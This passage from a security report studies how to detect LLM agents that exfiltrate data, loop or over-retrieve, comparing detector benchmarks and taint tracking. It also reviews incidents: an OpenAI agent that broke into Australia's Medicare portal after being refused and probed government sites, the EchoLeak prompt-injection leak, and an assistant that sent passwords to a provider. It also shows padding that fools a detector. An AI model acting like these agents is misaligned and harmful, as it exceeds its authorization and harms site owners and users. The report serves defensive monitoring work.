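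The content detector also misses some attacks. In one test run, it found 87 per cent of attacks that changed both inputs and results, but only 37 per cent of the 57 that changed inputs alone. An input-only attack might replace a single file path or identifier, and an email sent to the wrong address would differ from a normal one in a similarly small way. The detector reads only the first 512 characters of each input and result, so it can miss customer data further down a long email.

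On a second dataset, ATBench, which has shorter sessions and a wider range of tools, the best method reached an AUROC of only 0.784. It detected 61 per cent of attacks and flagged 21 per cent of normal sessions. The RAS-Eval result may also be flawed, because the normal sessions came from eight language models and the attacked ones from only one, so a content detector could have learned to recognise that model's writing style. Zavrak acknowledges this but had too few normal sessions from that model to rule it out.

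### Rare attacks, new tools and a new benchmark

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested features that come closer to volume. Their simplest detector reduces each session to ten numbers:

- the number of calls, the number of different tools and the ratio between them
- the number of times the agent called the same tool twice in a row
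- the number and share of calls to tools whose names contain a word such as "send", "delete" or "share"
- the average and maximum number of inputs per call
- the average and maximum length of the results

Other detectors also used the names of the tools, their order or the full text. The researchers trained them on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work, and set each threshold to flag 80 per cent of the attacks in the training data. They compared these detectors with AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that needs no such training. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves a goal that the user did not set.

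| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | Hijacked sessions detected | Normal sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real if 2% of sessions are hijacked | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten counts and sizes | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5% | 0.482 |
| Counts, sizes and tool names | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% | 0.473 |
| Counts, sizes and tool order | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 0.513 |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | At least 77% | 0.520 |
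| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% | 0.930 |

A detector using only counts and sizes would raise about 294 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which 16 would be real attacks. A 2 per cent attack rate is also high, at 200 times the rate in the earlier example of 2 exfiltrations among 20,000 sessions. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test data in eleven published evaluations. Zavrak's RAS-Eval test is at the top of that range.

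The false positive rate also depends on which normal sessions the test includes. AgentDrift contains "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector that uses counts, sizes and tool names flagged 12 per cent of ordinary normal sessions but 39 per cent of the hard negatives. If 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, 12 per cent of its alerts would be real if all the normal sessions were ordinary, but only 4 per cent if they were all hard negatives. An operator whose agents often send files outside the company for good reasons is likely to see a share closer to 4 per cent.

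Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names during testing to simulate the arrival of new tools. When they hid every name, the AUROC of the detector that uses tool order fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false positive rate rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. The detector that uses only the ten counts and sizes stayed at an AUROC of 0.830, because those features do not depend on which tools it has seen before. When about half the tools were unfamiliar, adding tool names to the counts and sizes no longer helped.

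Randomly hiding tool names during training as well kept the tool-order detector's false positive rate between 5 and 7 per cent. Its AUROC still fell to 0.794 with every name hidden, below the simpler detector's 0.830. An operator who regularly adds tools to an agent may therefore do better with simple counts, at least for ranking which sessions to investigate.

No detector trained on AgentDrift ranked runs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, better than chance (last column). AgentDojo contains recorded runs of five models on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. These runs did have information that detectors could learn from, because detectors trained and tested within AgentDojo reached AUROCs between 0.741 for counts and sizes and 0.996 for full text.

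The text detectors scored well partly because they learned wording that came from how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of ordinary sessions with no attack and only 5 per cent of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases occurred in 99.6 per cent of hijacked runs and in no normal run. A near-perfect score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the detector would recognise a new attack in an operator's own traffic.

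AlignmentCheck carried over much better. On AgentDojo, it detected 90 per cent of hijacked runs and flagged 17 per cent of normal ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of Llama as the judge, it detected 88 per cent and flagged only 4 per cent. But on AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31 per cent of normal sessions, so the better model did not solve false alerts. Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo, which may have inflated its results there.

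AlignmentCheck compares the user's request with the agent's actions, as an investigator would if an agent searched for salary files that nobody asked about. It does not read the tools' results, so the injected text can't influence it directly. Its success on AgentDojo suggests that this comparison is more useful on unfamiliar traffic than any fixed pattern of counts or phrases, though one monitor and two benchmarks can't establish that in general.

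### Learning what a normal session looks like

Operators usually have many normal sessions and few known attacks. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns mainly from normal sessions. It first works out which tools normally follow which. A language model then summarises the conditions for each step, for example that a report of knee pain leads to the orthopaedics department. The detector flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar sequence or breaks one of these conditions.

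The researchers tested the detector on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles purchasing requests. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the detector found 96 per cent of abnormal clinic sessions and 93 per cent of abnormal purchasing sessions. The reported figures imply that the tests used about 300 normal sessions per agent, and that the detector wrongly flagged 3 and 7 per cent of them. With other language models, the false positive rate ranged from about 1 to 36 per cent.

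In a test at a technology company, staff deliberately disturbed the tool sequences of a working agent, and the detector caught 132 of 140 cases. This detection rate does not measure how many normal sessions the company would have had to review. All three agents also followed fairly fixed workflows. A research agent can reach the same answer by many routes, and this kind of detector would probably flag legitimate ones it had not seen before.

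Zavrak cites one detector with "up to 98% detection" and another with a false positive rate of 66.7 per cent. The original papers show that these figures measure different things, so they do not mark the extremes of performance.

The 98 per cent figure comes from *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). It is the accuracy of a fault detector, and the experiment involved no attacks. The researchers ran a stock-market assistant on 525 requests, using every combination of three versions of its instructions and three language models. That makes 4,725 sessions, which matches the sum of the paper's normal and abnormal sessions, although the paper states a total of 4,275. They labelled a session abnormal if it strayed from the path experts expected, recorded an error, or called any agent or tool more than once.

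The detector used 16 features, including token counts, time taken and the number of steps. XGBoost found 97 per cent of the abnormal sessions and wrongly flagged about 1 of 271 normal ones. A method trained only on normal sessions found 96 per cent of the abnormal sessions and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the normal ones. On a second system, an assistant for research and writing, the false positive rates rose to roughly 12 and 24 per cent.

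The high scores on the first system may be partly due to the set-up. The detector's inputs included both the total number of steps and the number of different steps, which largely revealed whether the agent had called something twice. Each request also produced nine sessions. The paper describes a 70-15-15 split into training, validation and test data but doesn't mention keeping all the sessions from one request in the same part. If the sessions were split at random, the detector could have benefited from the familiarity that Zavrak measured.

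The 66.7 per cent comes from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026). The detector is a language model with 8 billion parameters, which Del Rosario trained further on 80,851 examples, although Zavrak's comparison lists it as tree-based. In the test, the model could label each of 30 sessions benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 10 of the 15 normal sessions malicious and the other 5 suspicious, and 9 of the 15 attacks malicious and the other 6 suspicious. An operator who investigated every session labelled suspicious or malicious would therefore have had to review all 30.

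With only 15 normal sessions, the result is consistent with a true rate from about 38 to 88 per cent. Del Rosario attributes the errors to the training data, an estimated 90 per cent of which concerned attacks. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless, and giving it an example of each kind, changed none of the overall figures. In one error, the model classified as exfiltration a session in which an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. A theft could follow the same steps, so a detector needs information on who was allowed to receive the report.

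Snowflake, a data-platform company, reports that this kind of context reduced false alerts in its own monitoring. A small language model screens each session, and a stronger model reviews the suspicious sessions along with the user's role and authorised work. In a trial with staff who test security by attacking systems, the first model found risky activity for every participant, but the second raised no alerts after considering their permissions.

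In a separate trial on about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One case was a real fault, where an agent shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were normal software development. Snowflake now processes about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2 per cent, or at most about 36. That number is manageable, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous sessions the system misses. These are Snowflake's own figures, and it plans to sell the product.

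### Volume, loops and over-retrieval in the tests

None of the published feature lists includes the number of bytes an agent sent to each destination, so the experiments can't show how well outbound volume detects a large theft. They provide evidence about two related measurements, the size of tool results and the number of calls.

Result size was an unreliable sign of an attack. On AgentDrift, attacked sessions had shorter results than normal ones. Average length was the most influential of the ten counts and sizes, so the detector learned to treat large results as a sign of safety, the opposite of what an operator who monitors volume assumes. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of filler (about 300 tokens) to the injected result in each attacked session, the detector that also used tool names found 3 per cent of attacks instead of 77. On AgentDojo, by contrast, hijacked runs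 had slightly longer results than normal ones.

The number of calls helped somewhat in telling hijacked from normal runs on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.675. In the simulated clinic that Liu and colleagues built, normal sessions averaged 4.7 calls. Abnormal sessions with an unfamiliar sequence averaged 3.4, and those with a familiar sequence but inconsistent content averaged 6.6. The purchasing agent showed the same pattern. A rule that flags only long sessions would tend to miss attacks that skip part of the normal work.

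Only Pathak and colleagues label loops. About half of the abnormal sessions in their stock-market data contained a repeated call. But their definition is much broader than a runaway loop, because it includes an agent that calls the same tool twice and then finishes. The numbers of steps and tools were among the most important features in their detectors. This supports counting calls to find repetition, but it doesn't show that the detectors could tell a stuck agent from a productive one. Abbasi and colleagues also count immediate repeats, but only as a possible sign of hijacking.

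None of these datasets has a label for over-retrieval. Some normal sessions may contain it, since few agents fetch exactly what they need, and the detectors would then have learned to accept it. A database query with a missing filter could therefore pass as normal or be flagged as a suspected hijack, and the published error rates don't show which is more likely.

Detectors built to find repetition may also miss other failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that when an agent leaves out a required step, the record can still look like ordinary text and tool use. A small theft through the usual email tool is similarly hard to detect, because the only visible difference may be the recipient or a few words of the message.

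### Following data from source to destination

Source-to-destination tracking checks for that difference directly. It records which sensitive items an agent read, then checks whether an item or a transformed copy of it later left through a tool and whether the recipient was allowed to have it. Security researchers often call this taint tracking, or information-flow control when the system also blocks forbidden transfers.

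In the billing example, the database tool could label the payment records as data that only the customer and the billing department may receive. The program around the agent would keep that label with the data, and the email tool would compare it with the recipient's address before sending. This check can stop a transfer before it happens, whereas Zavrak's detector and those that Abbasi and colleagues tested score a session only after it has finished.

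The difficult step is keeping the label attached, because a language model reads restricted and unrestricted text together and then writes something new. The software can't tell directly which parts of the input influenced the output. The cautious solution is to label everything the model writes after it has read a restricted item. This covers summaries, translations and encoded copies, but it also restricts harmless messages. Once the billing agent has read the payment records, even a one-line email to a courier about collecting a parcel at noon would carry the label.

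Alternatively, the software can compare outgoing text with the items the agent read. A shared account number is strong evidence of copying, while a shared common word such as "invoice" is very weak evidence. This method restricts fewer harmless messages but can miss data that the agent has summarised or encoded. For passwords and account numbers, an operator could apply the cautious label only to the most sensitive sources and use text comparison for the rest.

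The table applies tracking to variations on the billing session.

| Session | Sensitive data read | Data sent | Recipient | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One customer's payments | Two payment dates | That customer | Authorised |
| Missing database filter | All customers' payments | Two payment dates | That customer | Authorised, although the agent read too much |
| Email repeated in a loop | One customer's payments | The same two dates, 40 times | That customer | Authorised recipient, abnormal repetition |
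| File attached from disk | Customer file | The whole file | Outsider | Unauthorised |
| Disguised password | One password | An encoded copy | Outsider | Unauthorised, if the tracker recognises the copy |

Tracking could reveal the stolen password, which a volume threshold would miss. If an agent uses an outside model, its operator would also have to count the model's provider as a recipient. An unauthorised transfer may still be a mistake, so the investigator has to find the instruction that led to it.

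Zavrak's detector includes rudimentary tracking. It links two calls if the first 50 characters of one result appear in a later call's inputs, or if those inputs contain one of the result's first five words and that word is longer than four characters. It could therefore link a record that begins with "Customer" to any later email that uses the word. The detector also skips results longer than 1,000 characters. The payment records in the billing example are about 8,000 characters long, so it would not link them to anything.

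These links added little to detection. The best network that used them, along with links between consecutive calls, had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.896 for one that ignored all links. But this is a poor test of tracking, because the links don't show whether the data was sensitive or whether the recipient was allowed to have it.

The AgentRaft tests by Lin and colleagues, described earlier, come closer because they followed individual fields from the tool that read them to a third party. The 97 per cent accuracy in their manual check supports field-by-field tracking as a way to find careless disclosure. The figure covers only flagged fields, so it doesn't show how many unnecessary ones the method missed. It also doesn't measure how well a tracker would recognise data that an attacker had disguised.

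Tracking also has to cover every route by which data can leave. When an agent attaches a file straight from disk, the file tool must read the label from the file itself. Once data reaches a tool on another company's server, the operator usually can't track it further.

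## Case reports: what known incidents looked like in the data

Real incidents seldom leave the complete tool-call records that these experiments rely on. The published accounts draw instead on card charges, a security vendor's product, public web archives, documents presented to a parliament and a demonstration by researchers. Most give no byte counts, so several of the volumes below are estimates based on the earlier illustrative sessions.

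### A loop that showed up as card charges

In July 2026, Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, came home from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. Albergotti (2026) explains in *AI makes mistakes, too* that a software fault had erased his Codex chats, and he had asked Codex to revive an ambitious project. The agent then kept reviewing the same data on a computer that he could reach only remotely and wasn't checking. The charges totaled just under $500.

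That is about 100 charges. At 20 a day they would take five days, so the loop may have run for only part of the trip.

The bill gives only a very rough idea of how much data moved. Suppose the agent's context stayed near 200,000 tokens, and take the Claude Opus 5.5 prices quoted earlier as a stand-in for OpenAI's. Without caching, each call would cost $0.80 in input, so $500 would pay for 625 calls and 125 million tokens, or 0.5 GB of model traffic. With the whole context cached, each call would cost $0.04, so $500 would pay for 12,500 calls and 2.5 billion tokens, or 10 GB. If Codex was using the persistent connection it had largely adopted by April, far less would have crossed the network.

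A rule that checked each charge separately would never have triggered, because each was an ordinary $5. A $20 daily limit would have blocked the fifth charge about five hours after the first, since 20 charges a day is one every 72 minutes. Albergotti had spent little before the trip, so that limit would probably not have interrupted his normal work, but he had never set a daily limit. Prepaid credit would also have capped his spending if automatic top-ups had not kept replenishing it.

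The cause is less well supported than the cost. Codex, which had written the agent's prompt, told Albergotti that the agent had taken it "too literally". A model's explanation of an earlier run may be a plausible reconstruction, so it is weak evidence without the log. The repeated reading of the same data is better evidence of a loop, but Albergotti, who says he is not a software developer, published no record of the calls.

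### Passwords in ten ordinary sessions

A coding assistant at an unnamed company exposed much more while sending far less data. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* (November 2026) reports that a quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file and sent its contents to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks.

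Configuration files of this kind are usually short. If this one was 2 KB and the assistant read it at the start of a ten-call session, the host would have sent it with each of the nine later calls, adding 18 KB to a session that normally sends 560 KB. The file would have had to be about 390 KB to push the session over the earlier baseline's 4.08 MB threshold.

A longer window wouldn't have helped detect the leak. Over ten sessions the file adds 180 KB, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the normal ten-session total (about 1.9 MB, if the sessions are independent).

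The destination looked normal too, because the data went to the service that the assistant used for all its work. An operator who built a baseline during those three weeks would have recorded the leak as normal behaviour. The leak was visible only in the content. In one session the assistant wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output… I'd rotate them", meaning that the company should replace the passwords.

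This was over-retrieval followed by accidental disclosure. The assistant needed one token but fetched everything stored beside it. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file containing the token, it collected all the computer's environment variables, which held more passwords. Nobody appears to have intended the data to reach the AI provider, so the incident is not exfiltration as defined here.

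The account comes from NordLayer, a security company whose monitoring product, AI Scout, observed the session. TechRadar names no independent source, and NordLayer has an interest in showing that such products detect problems. The mechanism is still plausible. Vakaris Noreika, a cybersecurity expert at NordLayer, says that engineers often tell assistants to fetch credentials directly, and that agents don't retain rules from one session to the next. If so, the assistant's admission in one session would not stop it from reading the file in another.

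### Two hundred thousand requests for public data

OpenAI's agents caused incidents with both very high and very low traffic in the spring and summer of 2026. The highest-traffic incident that outside researchers have documented involved school statistics. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a report from the research lab Transluce, counted more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, an average of more than two per second.

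The requests appear to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a test of web research published by Google. The question is which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Answering it takes about eight figures, two for each state. Even if a thousand agents had worked on the question separately, they would have averaged 200 requests each. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part, so the waste per agent is uncertain, but together they clearly fetched more than the task needed.

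It also resembled a loop. Agents often tried the site's numerical codes one after another to find out which code stood for which school year. Each of these requests had a new input, so the test for exact repeats described earlier would probably have missed it. A limit on the number of requests per website would have caught it within minutes.

The same traffic included a rudimentary, unsuccessful attempt to break into the site. A volume alert could have drawn attention to that day's activity without revealing the attempt. If only one request in 200,000 was hostile, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing it.

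Hostile requests were similarly few elsewhere. At Library and Archives Canada, Cable and colleagues found 13 among 899, although they do not confidently attribute these to OpenAI. An earlier Transluce report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes three more targets, where the agents were again working on ordinary research tasks. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports seven probes against the University of New Mexico's digital library and 12 against Data USA, a site that publishes US government data. The agents obtained a file from the third target, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) notes that the file was already public.

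Both Transluce reports rely on public records from outside web services that the agents had used. These records cover about 30,000 requests to one service between November 2025 and September 2026, in addition to the much larger burst in June. They are incomplete, as Cable and colleagues acknowledge, because requests marked private would not appear. If an agent tried to read a website through one of these services, the operator's network log would list the service's address instead of the website's.

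### The Medicare portal

The most serious of these incidents barely increased the volume of data sent. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After the portal refused it certain information, the agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reproduces an email in which OpenAI said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a company spokesperson told the magazine the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

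No published account gives the number of bytes sent. Lists of file names and parts of program files are usually small, and the portal exists to hand out statistics, so a threshold on its total output would almost certainly not have triggered an alert. The new test file was a better clue, because a public statistics site has little reason to store files that visitors create, whatever their size.

The same transfer was outbound for the Australian government, whose server the information left, and inbound for OpenAI, whose agent sent short requests and received the results. The data therefore counted as retrieved volume, and almost nothing would have counted toward a limit on the agent's outbound volume. This was still exfiltration under the definition used here, because the agent went on to take data that the portal had refused it, even though OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not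 intend".

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The number of runs explains some of that delay, but not the next 29 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The agency's own systems had not raised an alarm in June. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would cover the reason.

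OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now sounds during tests if a model interacts with the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours. That is encouraging compared with 83 days for Medicare, but it is one incident, and the evidence is the company's own account. The alarm, as Kwon described it, responds to the kind of contact an agent makes, so it could in principle catch an intrusion too small for any volume threshold.

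### A leak small enough to fit in a web address

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could exploit the flaw with a single email containing a prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that when an employee later asked Copilot a question, its answer could include a web address with confidential text encoded in it. The employee's software requested that address automatically, which sent the text to the outsider.

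If each address carried 2,000 characters, one request would leak about 2 KB. That is enough for a password or the main terms of a contract, but less than 0.4 per cent of the illustrative normal session. An attacker would need 3,240 such requests to move the 6.48 MB file from the earlier example, and that many might exceed a threshold on outbound requests.

EchoLeak would also have evaded the check for new addresses that worked well in the base-rate example. In the demonstration, the request went first to a Microsoft service, which passed it on. A company's log would have shown its employee's software contacting Microsoft, which is routine.

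*EchoLeak* calls the flaw a "real-world" exploit because it affected a product in commercial use, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. That is only moderately reassuring, because a targeted employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft repaired its servers in May, and both published details on 11 June.

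Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither score reflects how little data a request could carry, but both are sensible for a flaw that needed no password and no click.

The same paper describes Shadowleak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail account. The research agent sent the outgoing request from the provider's systems, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might have had no record of it to check against a threshold. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. This too was a demonstration, with no publicly known victims.

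### Stolen credentials without a hijacked agent

In August 2025, attackers used stolen credentials to export customer records in bulk through Salesloft Drift, a chat tool that companies connect to their customer databases. They did not need to hijack a model, so a prompt-injection detector would have had no injected text to find. Such a theft is easily misclassified as an AI incident because the tool is a chatbot.

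In a theft of this kind, the records can go straight from the database to whoever holds the credentials, so the company's model gateway and its agents' tool logs would look normal. The database's own export log is the place to look, and a volume threshold works well there if the operator keeps a separate baseline for each connected tool. A chat tool that normally looks up one customer at a time should stand out if it suddenly exports whole tables.

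### Volume, destination and time to discovery

The table compares the incidents in which an agent or assistant moved the data, with the two main OpenAI incidents in separate rows. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has published baselines for any of these incidents.

| Incident | How much moved | Over what time | Who received it | Who noticed, and how | Would a volume threshold have fired? |
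|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti's Codex agent | Roughly 125 million to 2.5 billion tokens (estimate) | Probably several days | The model's provider | The user, from card charges after two weeks away | Yes, on daily tokens or spending |
| Password file | 2 KB, resent to a total of 180 KB (estimate) | 10 sessions in three weeks | The model's provider | A monitoring product, from the session's text | No |
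| US school statistics | More than 200,000 requests | One day | OpenAI's agents | Outside researchers, from a public web archive, by 25 September | Yes, on requests per website |
| Medicare portal | Statistics, file names and parts of program files | One early morning | OpenAI's agent | OpenAI, from a review of past runs, after 54 days | Almost certainly not |
| EchoLeak | About 2 KB per request (estimate) | One answer | The researchers, through a Microsoft service | The researchers, who found the flaw themselves | No |

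A threshold would have caught the two incidents in which the agent repeated itself or collected public data, but it would have missed the demonstrated attack and both incidents that exposed information to outsiders who should not have had it.

Albergotti's case was the only one in which a jump in consumption led to the discovery, and the charges had already accumulated by the time he looked. The burst of requests for school statistics was enormous, but the public account came from researchers studying an archive more than three months later. A large signal speeds up discovery only if somebody has set a limit on that measurement and acts when the agent reaches it.

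Knowing where the data went was only limited help in telling these incidents apart. In both the Codex and password incidents, it went to the usual model provider, but the Codex incident was a harmless, if expensive, loop, while the other exposed a company's passwords. EchoLeak's request also went first to a familiar address. An investigator would have had to read what the agent sent and, for EchoLeak, find the email that prompted the request.

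### Incidents that nobody reports

These incidents became public for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. Albergotti is a journalist and could write about his own bill. NordLayer sells a monitoring product. Transluce had access to web archives that happened to record the agents' requests, and the Medicare timeline emerged because a senator asked for the documents. A company that loses $5 to a loop has no reason to report it. A company that sends its passwords to a model provider may never find out, and if it does, it has good reason not to publish the incident.

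Times to discovery are biased for the same reason. An undiscovered leak has no discovery date, so the known delays leave out the longest ones. The 54 days OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach are therefore not a reliable guide to the typical delay.

Searching old records can reduce this gap for one kind of incident at a time. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had found no similar cases on Australian sites, Infobae reports. A search for such intrusions might miss a coding assistant that reads too much of a configuration file.

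Australia also plans to require AI companies to report immediately when one of their models acts out of control. The government's announcement sets no deadlines or penalties and does not define "out of control". As described, the requirement would apply to the companies that make the models, so it may reveal more cases like the Medicare one but few from businesses that only use agents.

Published cases also leave out the normal sessions around them. Twenty charges in a day revealed Albergotti's loop because he usually spent little, but a software team might reach that number every morning. An operator can't calculate a false positive rate from case reports, however many there are, because they don't show how often harmless sessions produce the same signal.

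## Surveys and usage records: how often it happens and who can tell

Surveys include companies that would never publish an incident, so they can give some idea of how common these problems are. Their results depend on what respondents noticed and which events the questions covered. Usage records don't have these limitations, but they rarely show why a session was large.

### Sessions that exceeded expectations

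Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, surveyed 250 managers of cloud and AI spending in the US, the UK and India between 27 August and 5 September. All were directors or above at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Ninety-seven per cent said an agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity, and 36 per cent said this had materially affected their budget or operations.

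The 97 per cent counts companies where agent use has ever exceeded expectations, so it will approach 100 per cent as companies use agents more, however well the agents work. Suppose a company's agents never malfunction, and it expects each session to stay below the 99th percentile of normal use. Each session then has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding expectations, and after 350 sessions the chance that at least one has done so is 97 per cent. The 36 per cent is more informative because one slightly long session wouldn't affect a large company's budget.

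Neither figure shows the cause. Cognizant combines loops with over-retrieval by using "runaway" both for agents that get stuck retrying a step or calling one tool and for agents that fetch too much data. A session can also exceed expectations because the task was large, the cache failed or somebody set the budget too low. A theft small enough to stay within expectations would not appear in the figure.

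Loop breakers, which automatically stop an agent that keeps repeating itself, were the least common safeguard in the survey. Only 32 per cent of the companies had them. 46 per cent had defined when a person steps in for most of their workflows. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), from another vendor, gives a similar figure of 30 per cent for companies with a formal "kill switch" for AI. But only 64 per cent of the companies in that survey ran AI in production and so needed a kill switch. If all the kill switches were at those companies, 47 per cent of them had one.

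### Data that left the organisation

For *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 433 IT and security professionals about data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive data on its way out and can block it or raise an alert. Sixteen per cent of respondents who had experienced data loss said that DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left.

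The 16 per cent figure comes from respondents who each described a single incident, their most significant one. Press reports have changed its meaning. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes it as 16 per cent of "reported detections", which suggests a share of all alerts. Mitchell (2026), in *Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration*, reports that 73 per cent of the organisations had a confirmed loss in the previous 24 months, so the 16 per cent probably represents about 50 people. The figure also understates how often DLP works, because an incident that the software blocks early is unlikely to be anyone's most significant one.

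IT Brew also reports that just over a third of the incidents were discovered after the data had left. That leaves about half, which DLP apparently neither blocked nor detected later. The survey covered email, cloud storage and removable drives as well as AI tools, so these results don't measure how well DLP detects leaks by agents.

Of the respondents, 54 per cent said that most of the alerts they reviewed were false positives, as the earlier base-rate calculation would predict. Colleagues had complained about enforcement to 71 per cent of respondents, and about three-quarters of those had relaxed it, mostly for particular teams. An operator who exempts a team because its agents trigger too many alerts also stops checking that team for data theft.

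*BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey of 400 security decision-makers at UK and US companies with more than 500 employees. BlackFog, which commissioned the survey, sells software against data theft. Forty-seven per cent had experienced an exposure of sensitive data through AI tools, and 77 per cent of organisations with an incident said that an approved tool was involved. This doesn't show that approved tools are riskier, because they may be the ones that employees use most. But data exposed through an approved tool would often have gone to an address the company expected, as in the password-file case, so a check for new destinations would have missed it.

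### Who can see the data leaving

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 48 per cent of respondents ranked generative AI as the top exfiltration risk, but only 29 per cent could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to such tools. Companies without such a report can still notice a jump in volume, but they would struggle to tell whether the extra data included anything sensitive.

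Netskope (2026), a security vendor, reports that 94 per cent of respondents to its own survey had gaps in their view of AI activity, and that 88 per cent could not distinguish personal AI accounts from corporate ones. This distinction matters for diagnosis because the company's contract with an AI provider covers only the corporate account. Both accounts may use the same provider at the same address, so a network log would show the same destination for both.

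Many companies also don't know which tools to monitor. Ido Livneh, head of the security company Jazz, told Mitchell that the average organisation Jazz observes uses nearly 170 AI tools and has approved fewer than 10. These organisations are Jazz's customers, so they may not be typical.

Jazz sponsored the Cloud Security Alliance survey and sells an alternative to rule-based DLP. Cognizant ends its article by promoting a product that makes AI costs "visible and predictable". High incident rates and low rates of safeguards help these companies sell their products. That doesn't make the figures false, but it can influence the choice of questions, the definition of an incident and the results chosen for the headline. For example, asking whether an incident has ever happened produces a higher figure than asking in what share of sessions it happened.

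The Cloud Security Alliance's involvement provides some protection against sponsor influence. Its *Nearly One Third of Organizations Are Struggling to Manage Cumbersome Data Loss* (2023) states that sponsors have no added influence on the content of its research. Sponsors can still help choose the questions, as Thales did when it sponsored the Alliance's *Unstructured Data Surges as Enterprises Struggle to Maintain Visibility and Security* (2026) and helped write the questionnaire.

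### How large normal sessions are

Two studies measured how many calls agents make in everyday use. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft 365 services. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers, including its authors, used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work.

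| Agent | What the study counted | Median session | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Enterprise Chat | Model calls | 3 | 52 |
| Microsoft, Deep Research | Model calls | 13 | 160 |
| Microsoft, Coding Agent | Logged events, mostly tool use | 14 | 963 |
| Claude Code and Codex | Tool calls | 25 | 1,438 |

In both studies, a session can include several requests from a user, so it is broader than the single task meant here. The skew remains when requests are counted separately. In the data that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median request led to 2 tool calls and the 99th percentile was 113, about the same ratio as for whole sessions.

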